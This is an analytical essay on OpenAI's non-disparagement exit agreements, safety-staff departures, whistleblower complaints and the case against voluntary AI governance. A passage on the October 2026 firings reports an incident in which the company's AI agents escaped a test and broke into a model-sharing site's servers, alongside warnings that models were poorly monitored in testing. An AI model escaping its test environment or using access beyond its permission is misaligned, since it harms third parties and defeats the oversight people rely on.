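After Piper's first article appeared, a spokesperson for OpenAI told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources understood this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

The next day, Altman wrote on social media that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, that the company had never used it, and that it should never have been there. He took responsibility and said he was embarrassed, but added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

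On 22 May OpenAI announced that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". It apologised for acting so late. In a memo to former employees, OpenAI confirmed that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and said it would not enforce clauses against recruiting its staff. Several former employees confirmed publicly that they had received the memo.

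The release left two gaps. It did not cover mutual clauses, which also bar the company from criticising the employee. Senior people are the most likely to have negotiated these, so some of those who know most may still be bound. OpenAI also made no firm promise about tender offers. Its spokesperson told Piper that former employees had historically been able to sell "at the same price regardless of where they work" and that the company did not expect this to change. That would reassure someone who had joined a competitor but not someone who had refused to sign, and Piper had seen OpenAI threaten a person who refused.

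OpenAI's central claim, that it never took back vested equity, appears to be true, since no one has produced a case in which it did. But this is a weak defence, because OpenAI would not have needed to carry out the threat if departing staff obeyed it.

### What the executives knew

The disputed part of the response is Altman's claim that he did not know OpenAI could cancel vested equity. Thirteen months earlier, he had signed incorporation documents that allowed it to do so. Gizmodo took the leaked papers to suggest that he did know. Piper asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the documents without his knowledge, and Kwon apologized without answering the question.

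Altman's signature is not conclusive evidence that he knew what the clauses said, since chief executives do not always read the long documents that lawyers draft for them to sign. The clauses also made equity depend on a "general release", and he could have approved that without realising that OpenAI's version contained a lifetime ban on criticism. But Altman denied knowing about the threat to equity itself, and it would be odd to overlook a term so far from industry custom.

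The evidence about other executives is stronger. Kwon signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the agreement that contained the ban. Kwon told staff in May that his team had caught the problem about a month earlier, yet the papers Lightcap signed on 29 April still contained the old terms. OpenAI stopped using those terms only after Piper's reporting.

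In April 2025, twelve former employees asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) quotes a declaration in which one of them, the researcher Todor Markov, called Altman "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" about his part in the agreements. According to Futurism, Markov said Altman denied knowing of the clause at a company-wide meeting, shortly before Vox published the documents with Altman's signature.

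Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, which is a reason to treat his account with caution. But he told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. His declaration is useful because it reports first-hand that Altman repeated the denial to OpenAI staff. It adds little on whether the denial was false, because Markov inferred that it was false from the same signatures everyone else had seen. The signatures prove that Altman approved the power to cancel equity, but not that he had read the clause or remembered it.

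### Ordinary practice and the complaint to the SEC

A lawyer who drafts employment agreements told the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz that what OpenAI had done was mostly standard. The lawyer said that anyone who receives equity should expect a non-disparagement clause, that it would be surprising if Anthropic did not use one too, and that people who signed without legal advice had themselves to blame. But the lawyer thought it was unfair to turn a routine release of claims into a permanent, secret promise of silence, and called the seven-day deadline highly unusual, saying 21 days would have been more normal.

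Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Piper that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". She was attacking the penalty for refusing the ban on criticism, while the other lawyer was mostly defending the ban itself, so the two do not really disagree. The agreements may also have been unenforceable, because a contract normally requires each side to give something and OpenAI was offering people what they already owned. But to establish this, a former employee would have had to fight the company in court with most of their family's wealth at stake.

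A non-disparagement clause also does more harm at OpenAI than at an ordinary firm. OpenAI had asked the public to rely on its safety promises, and former employees are among the few people who can tell outsiders whether it keeps them.

In June 2024, whistleblowers filed a more serious complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices agreements that discourage people from reporting to it. They alleged that OpenAI had made employees waive their federal rights to whistleblower compensation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024). Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said in July that the SEC had responded, but The Washington Post could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). Senator Chuck Grassley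 then asked OpenAI to provide, by 15 August, its revised agreements and the basis and outcome of any SEC investigation since 2023 (Grassley, 2024). More than two years later, the SEC does not appear to have announced any action on the allegation.

### How many people left

By the time Piper published her first article, OpenAI had been losing safety staff for six months. In *I lost trust*, Samuel (2024) counted at least five safety-minded employees, besides Sutskever and Leike, who had quit or been pushed out since the board crisis. In *OpenAI*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) named seven safety researchers who had left in about the same period: Sutskever, Leike, Kokotajlo, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Pavel Izmailov, William Saunders and Ryan Lowe. He left out Cullen O'Keefe, who had worked on policy and law. The two counts almost certainly overlap.

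The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports that OpenAI fired two of the seven, Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information. Aschenbrenner disputes this and says the company fired him for raising security concerns with the board. He said that before the firing, a lawyer asked him whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. He was also one of the few employees who had not signed the letter calling for Altman's return. If he is right, his case reflects worse on OpenAI than a resignation would, but it is evidence about how the company treats critics rather than why people decide to leave.

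The best-known figure is Kokotajlo's estimate, reported in August by Goldman (2024) in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. Goldman described this loss of about 14 people, or 47%, as "nearly half", though some later accounts have changed it to more than half. Kokotajlo had left in April and was counting from outside, but his figure is plausible because 15 departures can be identified by name. Goldman's article names eleven people who left, including Kokotajlo and Schulman, who had taken over Leike's area of research only in May, and Mowshowitz's list adds four others. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record and did not offer a different number.

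Ordinary turnover cannot explain the loss of 14 of the 30 researchers between January and August, but a single upheaval could explain most of it. AI safety teams have no established normal rate of turnover. Suppose that 30% of such researchers change jobs in an ordinary year, which is probably a high estimate. About six of the 30 would then have left in those months, and if each had decided independently, the chance of losing 14 or more would have been about one in 600. Their decisions were not independent, because colleagues often leave together and the end of the Superalignment team unsettled all its members at once.

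OpenAI was also growing fast, and a raw count of departures rises as a company grows, even if staff are no less happy. Kokotajlo's fraction avoids that problem, but he had left in April and might not have known about researchers hired since.

In October 2024 Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, resigned, and the company disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI. In February 2026 OpenAI also disbanded its Mission Alignment team. Altman had announced Joshua Achiam as that team's leader in September 2024. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, OpenAI moved the team's seven employees to other teams and gave Achiam the title of "chief futurist". The team's job was to promote the company's mission, so its closure indicates less about technical safety work than the end of Superalignment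 did.

### Salib's argument from departures

The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, argued that the departures were an alarm bell. Sutskever, Leike, Kokotajlo and O'Keefe all believed that advanced AI could be catastrophic. In his view, OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world for people with that belief to work, because it had the best models to study, immense resources, and a good position from which to warn the public if a dangerous system arrived. Leaving meant giving up perhaps their best chance of making progress on the problem they thought most important. Salib concluded that they would leave only if OpenAI had clearly abandoned its commitment to safety work.

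Salib also considered other explanations. If the people who left had never really believed in the danger, or if OpenAI had found that the danger was not real or had already solved it, Sutskever and Leike could have stayed at the company and moved to equally well-paid work on making models more capable. Even if opinion inside OpenAI had sincerely changed, Salib thought it would be reckless to close the team ten months after setting it up to deal with an existential threat. He concluded that either OpenAI had stopped taking safety seriously or all these people were delusional.

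The claim that only abandonment could make such people leave is the weak step, because a researcher who wants to reduce the risk compares OpenAI with the alternatives. A better opportunity elsewhere can therefore have the same effect as a decline at OpenAI. Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded and which had strong models of its own. If a researcher's rating of the usefulness of safety work at OpenAI falls from 80 to 60 out of 100, and the same work at Anthropic rates 70, the researcher should move even though OpenAI has not abandoned safety work.

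Of Salib's four examples, Leike and Kokotajlo said publicly that they had left over safety, but Salib cites no such statement from O'Keefe. The fourth, Sutskever, wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AGI. Fortune noted that he endorsed Altman, Brockman, Murati and his successor, Jakub Pachocki, and seemed to be leaving for a personal project.

Sutskever's farewell is poor evidence of his private views, however, because he wrote it before OpenAI withdrew the exit agreements. Six months earlier, he had voted to remove Altman after accusing him of persistent lying in a memo to the board. He may have changed his mind by the time he left, but the farewell cannot show that he had.

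Brundage's friendly exit is harder for Salib to explain, because OpenAI had dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers by then. In his farewell essay, Brundage said he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. He also wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading lab, nor the world was ready for AGI. He fits neither of Salib's two possibilities, since he was evidently worried about the risk but left on good terms and did not single out his employer.

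Salib also doesn't consider the people who stayed. Kokotajlo told Goldman that he had friends still working on AGI safety at OpenAI, and that some former members of the Superalignment team could pursue similar projects on other teams. If a worried researcher's resignation is evidence that a company has abandoned safety, a worried colleague's decision to stay should count as evidence against that conclusion.

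The departures are good evidence that many of OpenAI's safety researchers had lost confidence in its leaders, but much weaker evidence that the company had stopped doing safety work. Kokotajlo's own account supports this more modest conclusion. He described people "individually giving up" as OpenAI turned towards products. He said that those focused on AGI safety were losing influence and that communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what researchers could publish. Altman later conceded part of this. Tech Brew quotes him as telling The New Yorker in 2026 that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff".

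### Resignations at other companies

OpenAI's competitors lose safety researchers too. Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic and Alex Turner from Google DeepMind in 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at Anthropic and OpenAI for three years, left Anthropic that September and protested much more publicly. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him.

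Several of OpenAI's disillusioned researchers had gone to Anthropic. If people also leave Anthropic in alarm, a resignation over safety is not enough to single out OpenAI as irresponsible. Coxon blamed the race between the companies, whereas Leike had criticised OpenAI's priorities. OpenAI's losses in 2024 still stand out because both leaders of one team left in a single week and nearly half of a specialised group left within months. No one has published a comparable count for Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so the comparison is rough.

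### Who could speak

The exit agreements allowed praise and forbade criticism, so the public heard a biased sample of opinions. If ten people left unhappy about safety and four left content, and nine of the unhappy ones signed and kept quiet, the public would hear from one critic and up to four people with kind words, and would naturally conclude that most leavers were satisfied. The silence of people who left before OpenAI released them from the agreements therefore doesn't show that they were content.

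The former employees who did speak were not typical. Before OpenAI released people from their non-disparagement terms, a critic could lose most of their family's wealth, so those who spoke were probably the ones with the strongest convictions or the ones who could best afford the loss. Kokotajlo's severity is therefore a poor guide to how the average departing employee felt. The public record from those months probably understates how many former employees were unhappy and overstates how unhappy they were on average.

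The agreements may also have affected the board crisis of November 2023. A former employee who could have backed up the directors' complaint about Altman's candour would have risked losing a great deal of money by doing so. No one can know whether anyone would have come forward without the agreements, or whether that would have changed the outcome.

More criticism appeared after OpenAI released former employees from the agreements, which is partial evidence that the agreements had been suppressing it. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. The twelve who joined the Musk case in 2025 included Markov and Jeffrey Wu, who had both left in 2024. But many others who left have still said nothing critical. Some presumably have no complaint, and others may still hold equity that they can sell only when OpenAI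 allows it.

The secrecy clause also stayed in force for some people after the release. One former employee found that OpenAI's memo had lifted the ban on criticism but apparently not the ban on mentioning the agreement. This person said nothing about either ban until the company gave permission. Others may have reached the same conclusion and never asked for permission.

Ordinary confidentiality rules also remained, which helps explain why so much of the criticism was vague. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that the June letter's signatories accused the company of recklessness but offered few details. A former employee who may give an opinion but not the facts behind it can say "I lost trust" and little else. Outsiders then have to judge the charge mainly by the reputation of the person making it.

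### The firings of October 2026

A recent dispute raises a similar problem for current employees. Around 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, in which the company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of a site where developers share models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident.

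OpenAI said that the three researchers it fired had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes a company statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He objected that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company had accused her of opening an executive's email, which it had given her access to for recruiting work.

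Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research. The three researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Based on what was known in early October, Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that they would probably not qualify legally as whistleblowers, because the alleged disclosures went to a private group and not to the government.

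OpenAI has not published the specific violations, so outsiders cannot tell whether it punished misconduct or dissent. Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives demanded an explanation in a letter of 29 October. They wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

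Only people who still work at the company can give a warning like that early enough to matter. The three researchers wrote that abrupt firings such as theirs "are chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the firings, colleagues who do not know those grounds cannot tell which conversations with outside safety groups could get them fired, and may avoid all of them.

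## Who joined these events into one argument, and how does it run?

Several writers built the combined case, which is the argument that the board crisis and the events of 2024 together show that voluntary governance has failed. They were not all trying to prove the same thing. The earliest critics concluded in November and December 2023 that OpenAI had discredited self-regulation, before most of the evidence against the company was public. Outsiders then knew nothing about the compute shortage or the exit agreements. Other writers later added those events, and several more, to the board crisis.

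### Verdicts on the board crisis alone

Lostri and colleagues wrote eleven days after Altman's dismissal and could draw only on that episode. They still extended its lesson from OpenAI's odd legal structure to voluntary commitments across the industry, because they thought AI companies had "no credible way" to commit to moving slowly. Some of their support came from cybersecurity, where they already saw the same pattern. For decades, they wrote, the US government had offered software makers voluntary frameworks, but the approach failed because secure design slows development and does not pay. The Biden administration eventually called for making manufacturers more accountable.

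They also treated the board's reported offer of Altman's job to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as a sign that safety concerns drove the dismissal. Toner and the WilmerHale review later contradicted this, but the main point still holds because the directors failed to keep Altman out, whatever their reason for dismissing him.

Rumman Chowdhury, who had worked at Twitter, drew a similar conclusion in The Information in December 2023. According to the article's subtitle, the OpenAI drama "shows that companies can't police themselves". Chowdhury argued more generally that companies serve the public good when it aligns with profit, which she called a fact rather than a condemnation. Her other example was the sale of Twitter, during which its staff grew familiar with the term "fiduciary responsibility". If profit always decides, as Chowdhury thought, self-regulation would be unreliable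 even without the OpenAI crisis, so the crisis adds little to the argument.

### How writers joined the events in May 2024

In the week of 13 May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated its new model GPT-4o, Sutskever and Leike resigned, and Piper exposed the exit agreements. The following Monday, the actress Scarlett Johansson accused the company of using a voice that sounded like hers. Casey Newton covered all of this in one Platformer article, *OpenAI loses its voice*.

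Johansson said that Altman had spent much of a year trying to get her to voice ChatGPT, and that she declined. In September 2023 OpenAI released a set of voices, and users thought one of them, Sky, sounded like her. Altman had called *Her*, in which Johansson voices an AI assistant, his favourite film. He asked her agent to reconsider two days before the May demonstration, and posted the film's title on X after it. Johansson hired lawyers, who wrote two letters asking how OpenAI had made the voice, and the company withdrew it.

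OpenAI replied that the voice belonged to a different professional actress, whom it could not name for privacy reasons. Altman said the company had cast her before it first contacted Johansson, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI also wrote that AI voices should not deliberately mimic a celebrity's distinctive voice.

Newton went beyond the evidence in concluding that after Johansson refused, OpenAI went ahead with a voice "as similar to hers as it could get". If Altman's dates are right, OpenAI hired the actress before Johansson refused. As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out, it could still have picked her because she sounded like Johansson, since a company that auditions hundreds of people can find a close match without asking anyone to imitate. Altman's post about the film encouraged the comparison.

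Newton included this because it bore on Altman's candour, though none of it concerns catastrophic risk or any safety promise. He thought it made the old board's charge that Altman was not "consistently candid" worth revisiting. He also suggested that the crisis might have led OpenAI to give safety work a lower priority once Altman was back. Many people had wrongly blamed safety advocates for the dismissal, he wrote, so the change was unsurprising.

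Two days later Salib reinterpreted the board crisis in light of the departures. He wrote that in November the dispute could have passed for ordinary corporate politics, with directors resenting a charismatic founder's power, but the resignations of people who feared advanced AI made that harder to believe. This improved on the articles of 2023 because Salib used later events to choose between two explanations of an earlier one. However, he argued only that OpenAI had abandoned safety for profit and begun to act like a normal company, and he proposed no law.

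Salib also overstated how well the board's complaint supported his argument. He wrote that the directors had not trusted Altman to share "safety-relevant information", but their public statement had not mentioned safety, and Toner raised her complaint about safety processes only after Salib's article appeared.

#### Krueger's warning

On the day Salib's article appeared, policy researcher Gretchen Krueger announced that she had resigned from OpenAI on 14 May. Her words, quoted in Business Insider's *Another OpenAI employee announced she quit over safety concerns* (2024), have a different meaning in context from the one reported. She reportedly warned against treating concerns about the company as disconnected, which would have made her an early supporter of the combined case.

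Krueger shared Sutskever's and Leike's concerns and added others, including accountability, transparency, documentation, policy enforcement, and AI's effects on inequality, rights and the environment. She wrote that these concerns should not be "misread as narrow, speculative, or disconnected" and that technology companies can weaken their critics by dividing them. She was asking people who worry about future catastrophes and people who worry about present harms to stand together, but she did not argue that the events at OpenAI together proved anything.

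Krueger, who resigned the same week as Sutskever and Leike, also wrote that she had decided independently, a few hours before she heard they were leaving.

#### The former directors' article

Toner and McCauley (2024) made the best-known statement of the case in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, which The Economist published on 26 May. They wrote that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and argued more plainly than any earlier critic that if any company could have governed itself while building advanced AI safely, it would have been OpenAI. In their view, OpenAI's unprecedented structure had seemed worth trying but did not work.

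Toner said that she and McCauley had written most of the article before the events of the weeks preceding its publication, though its date makes it easy to mistake for a summary of the resignations, the exit agreements and the compute shortage. They based it on what they had seen as directors. The article therefore belongs with the judgments made in 2023, although Toner and McCauley knew far more than any outsider did, and it cannot count as a second opinion on what was revealed in May.

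Capital Brief's *OpenAI's Australian former board member claims 'toxic culture of lying'* quotes the former directors' separate charge against Altman. They wrote that his long-standing patterns of behaviour had increasingly constrained the board and that several senior leaders had privately accused him of cultivating "a toxic culture of lying". Taylor and Summers, replying for the new board, rejected the account of Altman but agreed that AI needs effective regulation, so a reader could accept either half of the article without the other.

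At the end of May, Mowshowitz listed the exit agreements, the resignations, the compute pledge, the Sky voice and, in brackets, the attempt to remove Altman, and called them together a consistent pattern of deception. He told people to think hard before working at OpenAI and wrote that the new board could reasonably dismiss Altman a second time. Ravi Parikh, one of the commentators he quoted, reasoned that a company caught doing several outrageous things for little gain probably has a broken culture, and that outsiders have yet to discover dozens of other things. The combined case relies heavily on inferences like this one, in which each exposed incident counts as evidence of hidden ones.

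### From one company to the industry

The open letter of June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied the argument to AI companies in general, although most of its signatories had worked at OpenAI. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) reprints it in full. The signatories wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that they did not believe "bespoke structures of corporate governance are sufficient to change this". They added that the companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell civil society. They argued that as long as governments provide no effective oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account.

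They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. A company will not use contracts to stop criticism about risks, or punish critics by "hindering any vested economic benefit".
2. It will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will let staff raise such concerns publicly, provided they protect trade secrets.
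4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The letter names no company, but its opening principle was clearly written with OpenAI in mind. The wording about vested economic benefits would also cover excluding former staff from share sales, which OpenAI had not ruled out when it released them from their exit agreements.

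The signatories wrote that companies' self-made rules were inadequate, but asked companies to adopt four more as a stopgap until real oversight existed. Unlike Salib, they inferred the danger from what companies gain by secrecy rather than from a list of OpenAI's failings. According to Platformer, OpenAI told the New York Times that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

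#### The week of testing for GPT-4o

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported an incident directly relevant to a promise to the US government. Its article draws on three anonymous people familiar with the matter. OpenAI's leaders had set a date in May for the launch of GPT-4o, the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. Testers had to fit their evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees, and OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before testing had begun. One of the three people said, "We basically failed at the process."

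A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, gave a more favourable account. The team had rehearsed and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April it had also agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. He considered a week sufficient, but admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and that this was not the best way to do it. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that it had cut corners. She said that it had carried out extensive internal and external tests to comply with the White House commitments and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work. OpenAI promised more time in future.

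OpenAI probably did not break its promise to the White House to test its models. It tested GPT-4o, and the White House text sets no minimum time for testing. Employees expected the model to pass, and nobody has reported that the tests missed anything. The fallback plan is good evidence that the evaluations could have changed what OpenAI released.

The results could hardly have changed the release date, though. The leadership had already chosen it, and OpenAI had warned its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the leadership, that the group would have limited time for analysis. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, told the Post that outsiders have "no meaningful assurances" that companies faithfully follow their internal policies. In this case, the public learned how OpenAI had applied its policy only because insiders talked.

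#### The Senate hearing

On 17 September 2024 Saunders and Toner testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Saunders had worked at OpenAI for three years, on the team that became Superalignment, and had resigned in February. He told the senators that the company had repeatedly put deploying quickly ahead of rigour, and that Superalignment's leaders had resigned after struggling to get resources. He added that OpenAI would claim to be improving, but he and others who had resigned doubted it would be ready in time.

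Saunders then extended his argument from OpenAI to the whole industry, a step on which the combined case depends. "This is true not just with OpenAI," he wrote, because "the incentives to prioritize rapid development apply to the entire industry". He gave this as the reason a policy response is needed. In his spoken testimony, transcribed in Hendrix (2024), *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI*, he said "deployment" instead of "development", which is closer to the complaint about GPT-4o. Saunders had inside knowledge of OpenAI, but he inferred his claim about its rivals from their incentives and gave no examples of their conduct.

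Saunders also said that for long periods, OpenAI's systems had vulnerabilities that would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Most later lists leave this out. His testimony does not show that OpenAI broke its White House commitment on model weights, because he did not say whether the vulnerabilities still existed when the company made it, and the commitment did not cover GPT-4 anyway. But the vulnerabilities may be more serious than the Sky voice, which got far more attention.

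In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) explained more fully why AI companies in general face this pressure. They need billions of dollars for chips and data centres, and they compete for a small number of researchers who want to work at the most exciting laboratory. Nobody has a settled method for measuring how dangerous a model is, so a company that tries to behave well has a strong reason to hurry and no clear standard for when to wait. In some companies, she wrote, the launch date determines how much safety work gets done. Her time on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line".

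This account is better than one based on greed alone because it also explains how well-meaning people could produce a week like the one before the GPT-4o launch. Toner still saw value in some of what the companies had done voluntarily. In a footnote, she called commitments of the form "if a model can do this, then we will do that" a helpful emerging framework for government oversight, and listed OpenAI's Preparedness Framework among the examples.

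The senators had reached a similar conclusion from social media. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said Congress should learn from that industry not to trust big technology companies. He recalled Altman assuring him in his office that there would be safeguards and red teams. Two of the four witnesses had worked at Google and Meta, so the hearing did not depend on OpenAI alone.

#### Lovely's articles

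Twelve days later, the journalist Garrison Lovely cited the exit agreements as evidence against relying on the White House commitments. In *Laws Need to Catch Up to Artificial Intelligence’s Unique Risks*, a guest essay for the New York Times, Lovely (2024) argued that voluntary commitments place enormous trust in companies, and that the industry in general, "and OpenAI in particular", had shown itself unworthy of that trust. Almost all his examples came from OpenAI, so the essay supports the claim about the company much better than the claim about the industry. He asked for a narrow federal law to protect AI employees who take safety concerns to Congress.

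In October, when Brundage resigned, Lovely joked in his newsletter, Obsolete, that OpenAI was "compressing decades of corporate scandals into a single year". His list included the failed dismissal of Altman, the end of Superalignment, the missing compute and the exit agreements. It also included less familiar events, such as OpenAI's removal of Aleksander Madry from a senior safety role in July and its opposition to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, after years of saying it favoured regulation. Lovely repeated much of this list in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* when another official left.

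Some items became less accurate as writers repeated them. Goldman reported that "nearly half" of the safety staff had left, but Lovely's October article was among those that said more than half. Salib was among those who wrongly described the compute pledge as a promise to the Superalignment team. These errors are small, but they all make OpenAI look worse, and a reader who sees the list for the fifth time has little reason to check it.

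### The collections of 2025 and 2026

Two watchdog groups, The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published the largest collection of this material, *The OpenAI Files* (2025), on 18 June 2025. It grouped the evidence under four headings: OpenAI's restructuring, Altman's integrity, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest. The accompanying press release, Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), reported more than 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees. Nolan's *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (2025) noted that news outlets had already published much of the information, so the source count reflects how much people had written about OpenAI more than how much the company had done.

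The new element was the restructuring, in which OpenAI planned to remove the cap on investors' returns. The two groups wrote that OpenAI had admitted doing this to satisfy investors who had made their money conditional on the change. This is some of the best evidence that commercial pressure altered OpenAI's safeguards, because it comes from the company and does not depend on a judgment of Altman's character.

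The two groups called the restructuring "a natural experiment in what happens when idealism collides with economic forces". A natural experiment normally needs a comparison, such as a similar laboratory that did not need investors, and they had none. They also drew different conclusions in different places. In the press release, the Tech Oversight Project's director, Sacha Haworth, accused Altman of lying repeatedly and told lawmakers to be warier of OpenAI. In the collection, the groups wrote that OpenAI still had "a narrow window to reclaim its mission" and proposed reforms for it to adopt, which implies that they did not think self-governance was hopeless. In The Verge's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works* (2025), Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project described the work as archival and left readers to draw their own conclusions.

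In April 2026, Farrow and Marantz greatly strengthened the evidence about Altman's honesty with an investigation in The New Yorker, and asked in their title whether he can be trusted. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, Marcus cited the article as a reason for outside review. He asked readers to imagine a future OpenAI model that could enable a massive biological or cyber attack, and to consider whether they would want Altman alone to decide whether to release it. It is a good question, but most people would say no even if the executive had a spotless reputation.

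### The argument in five steps

Taken together, these texts support an argument that runs as follows:

1. OpenAI was in an unusually good position to govern itself.
2. Its board, its public pledge of compute, its safety staff and its internal critics each failed as a check on the company.
3. Commercial pressure explains these failures.
4. Rival companies face the same pressure.
5. Therefore the public cannot rely on voluntary governance of AI.

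The claim about OpenAI's good position comes from Toner and McCauley, and the argument needs it to extend from OpenAI to other companies. Companies under equal pressure may not all fail, since some may have better defences. But if the company with the best defences gave way, the others probably would too. Checking whether OpenAI had the best defences requires examining its rivals as well.

Critics say four checks failed, but "failed" means something different for each. The directors used their power but could not make the result last. The pledge of compute probably never produced what its readers expected. The safety researchers had no veto, so they could only argue, and many left when they lost. The exit agreements silenced former employees who might have become critics. These differences help the argument in one respect, because people expect such checks to back each other up. A company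 with a weak board might still have outspoken staff, for example, but OpenAI's critics found fault with every check at once.

The events on the critics' lists are more mixed than the phrase "broken promises" suggests.

| Event | Did OpenAI break a stated commitment? | Did the event expose a weak structure? |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's dismissal and return | No | Yes, the board could not enforce its decision |
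| Superalignment's compute and closure | Probably, on the ordinary reading | Yes, outsiders could not check the pledge |
| Exit agreements | No public commitment covered them | Yes, former staff could not speak freely |
| Departures of safety staff | No | Not by themselves |
| Sky voice | Not shown | No |
| GPT-4o testing | Not shown | Yes, the launch date came before the results |

The compute pledge is the only commitment OpenAI probably broke, and Kahn and the other reporters who covered it relied mainly on anonymous sources. Four of the six events exposed a weak structure. The list is therefore fairly good evidence that nobody could enforce OpenAI's commitments and structures, but poor evidence that the company broke its commitments. The departures and the Sky voice show neither a breach nor a weak structure. The departures may still show how insiders judged the company, but the case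 against self-regulation is just as strong without the Sky voice.

The claim about commercial pressure is the weakest premise about OpenAI because the evidence for it varies so much from event to event. It fits the GPT-4o launch well. OpenAI held its demonstration the day before Google's annual developer conference, and Platformer described the company as determined to show Google up. The claim also fits the board crisis, in which Microsoft's job offers gave the staff somewhere to go, and it fits the compute shortage if OpenAI kept its better chips for paying work, which the company disputes. It explains the exit agreements less well. The threat to vested equity dated from 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, and a company can want to silence its critics without pressure from competitors.

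The critics supported their claim about rivals more with reasoning than with cases. Saunders and Toner described incentives that any company building advanced AI would face, and their reasoning does not depend on what happened at OpenAI. In this argument, OpenAI's record serves only to show that such incentives can defeat safeguards that looked strong on paper.

The conclusion also varies in strength. Toner and McCauley wrote that self-governance cannot "reliably" withstand profit incentives, which allows that it sometimes will. Lostri and her co-authors called meaningful self-regulation a chimera. The events can support the weaker claim, since one failure is enough to show that a method is not reliable, but they cannot show that self-regulation never works.

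### Dishonest leaders or weak rules?

Many of these texts combine the argument against self-regulation with the claim that OpenAI's leaders are dishonest. Mowshowitz and Marcus cared mainly about honesty, while Saunders and the signatories of the June letter cared mainly about incentives and oversight. Toner and McCauley made both arguments, as did the OpenAI Files.

The two conclusions call for different remedies. If the problem is Altman's dishonesty, a board could solve it by replacing him, but if companies under pressure drop their own safeguards, his successor would face the same problem. The conclusions also rely on the same evidence, and the more the failures of 2023 and 2024 were due to Altman's character, the less they show about companies run by other people. A critic who proves that Altman lied to the board therefore gives a defender of self-regulation the excuse that OpenAI had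 a bad chief executive and that Anthropic or Google DeepMind may have a better one.

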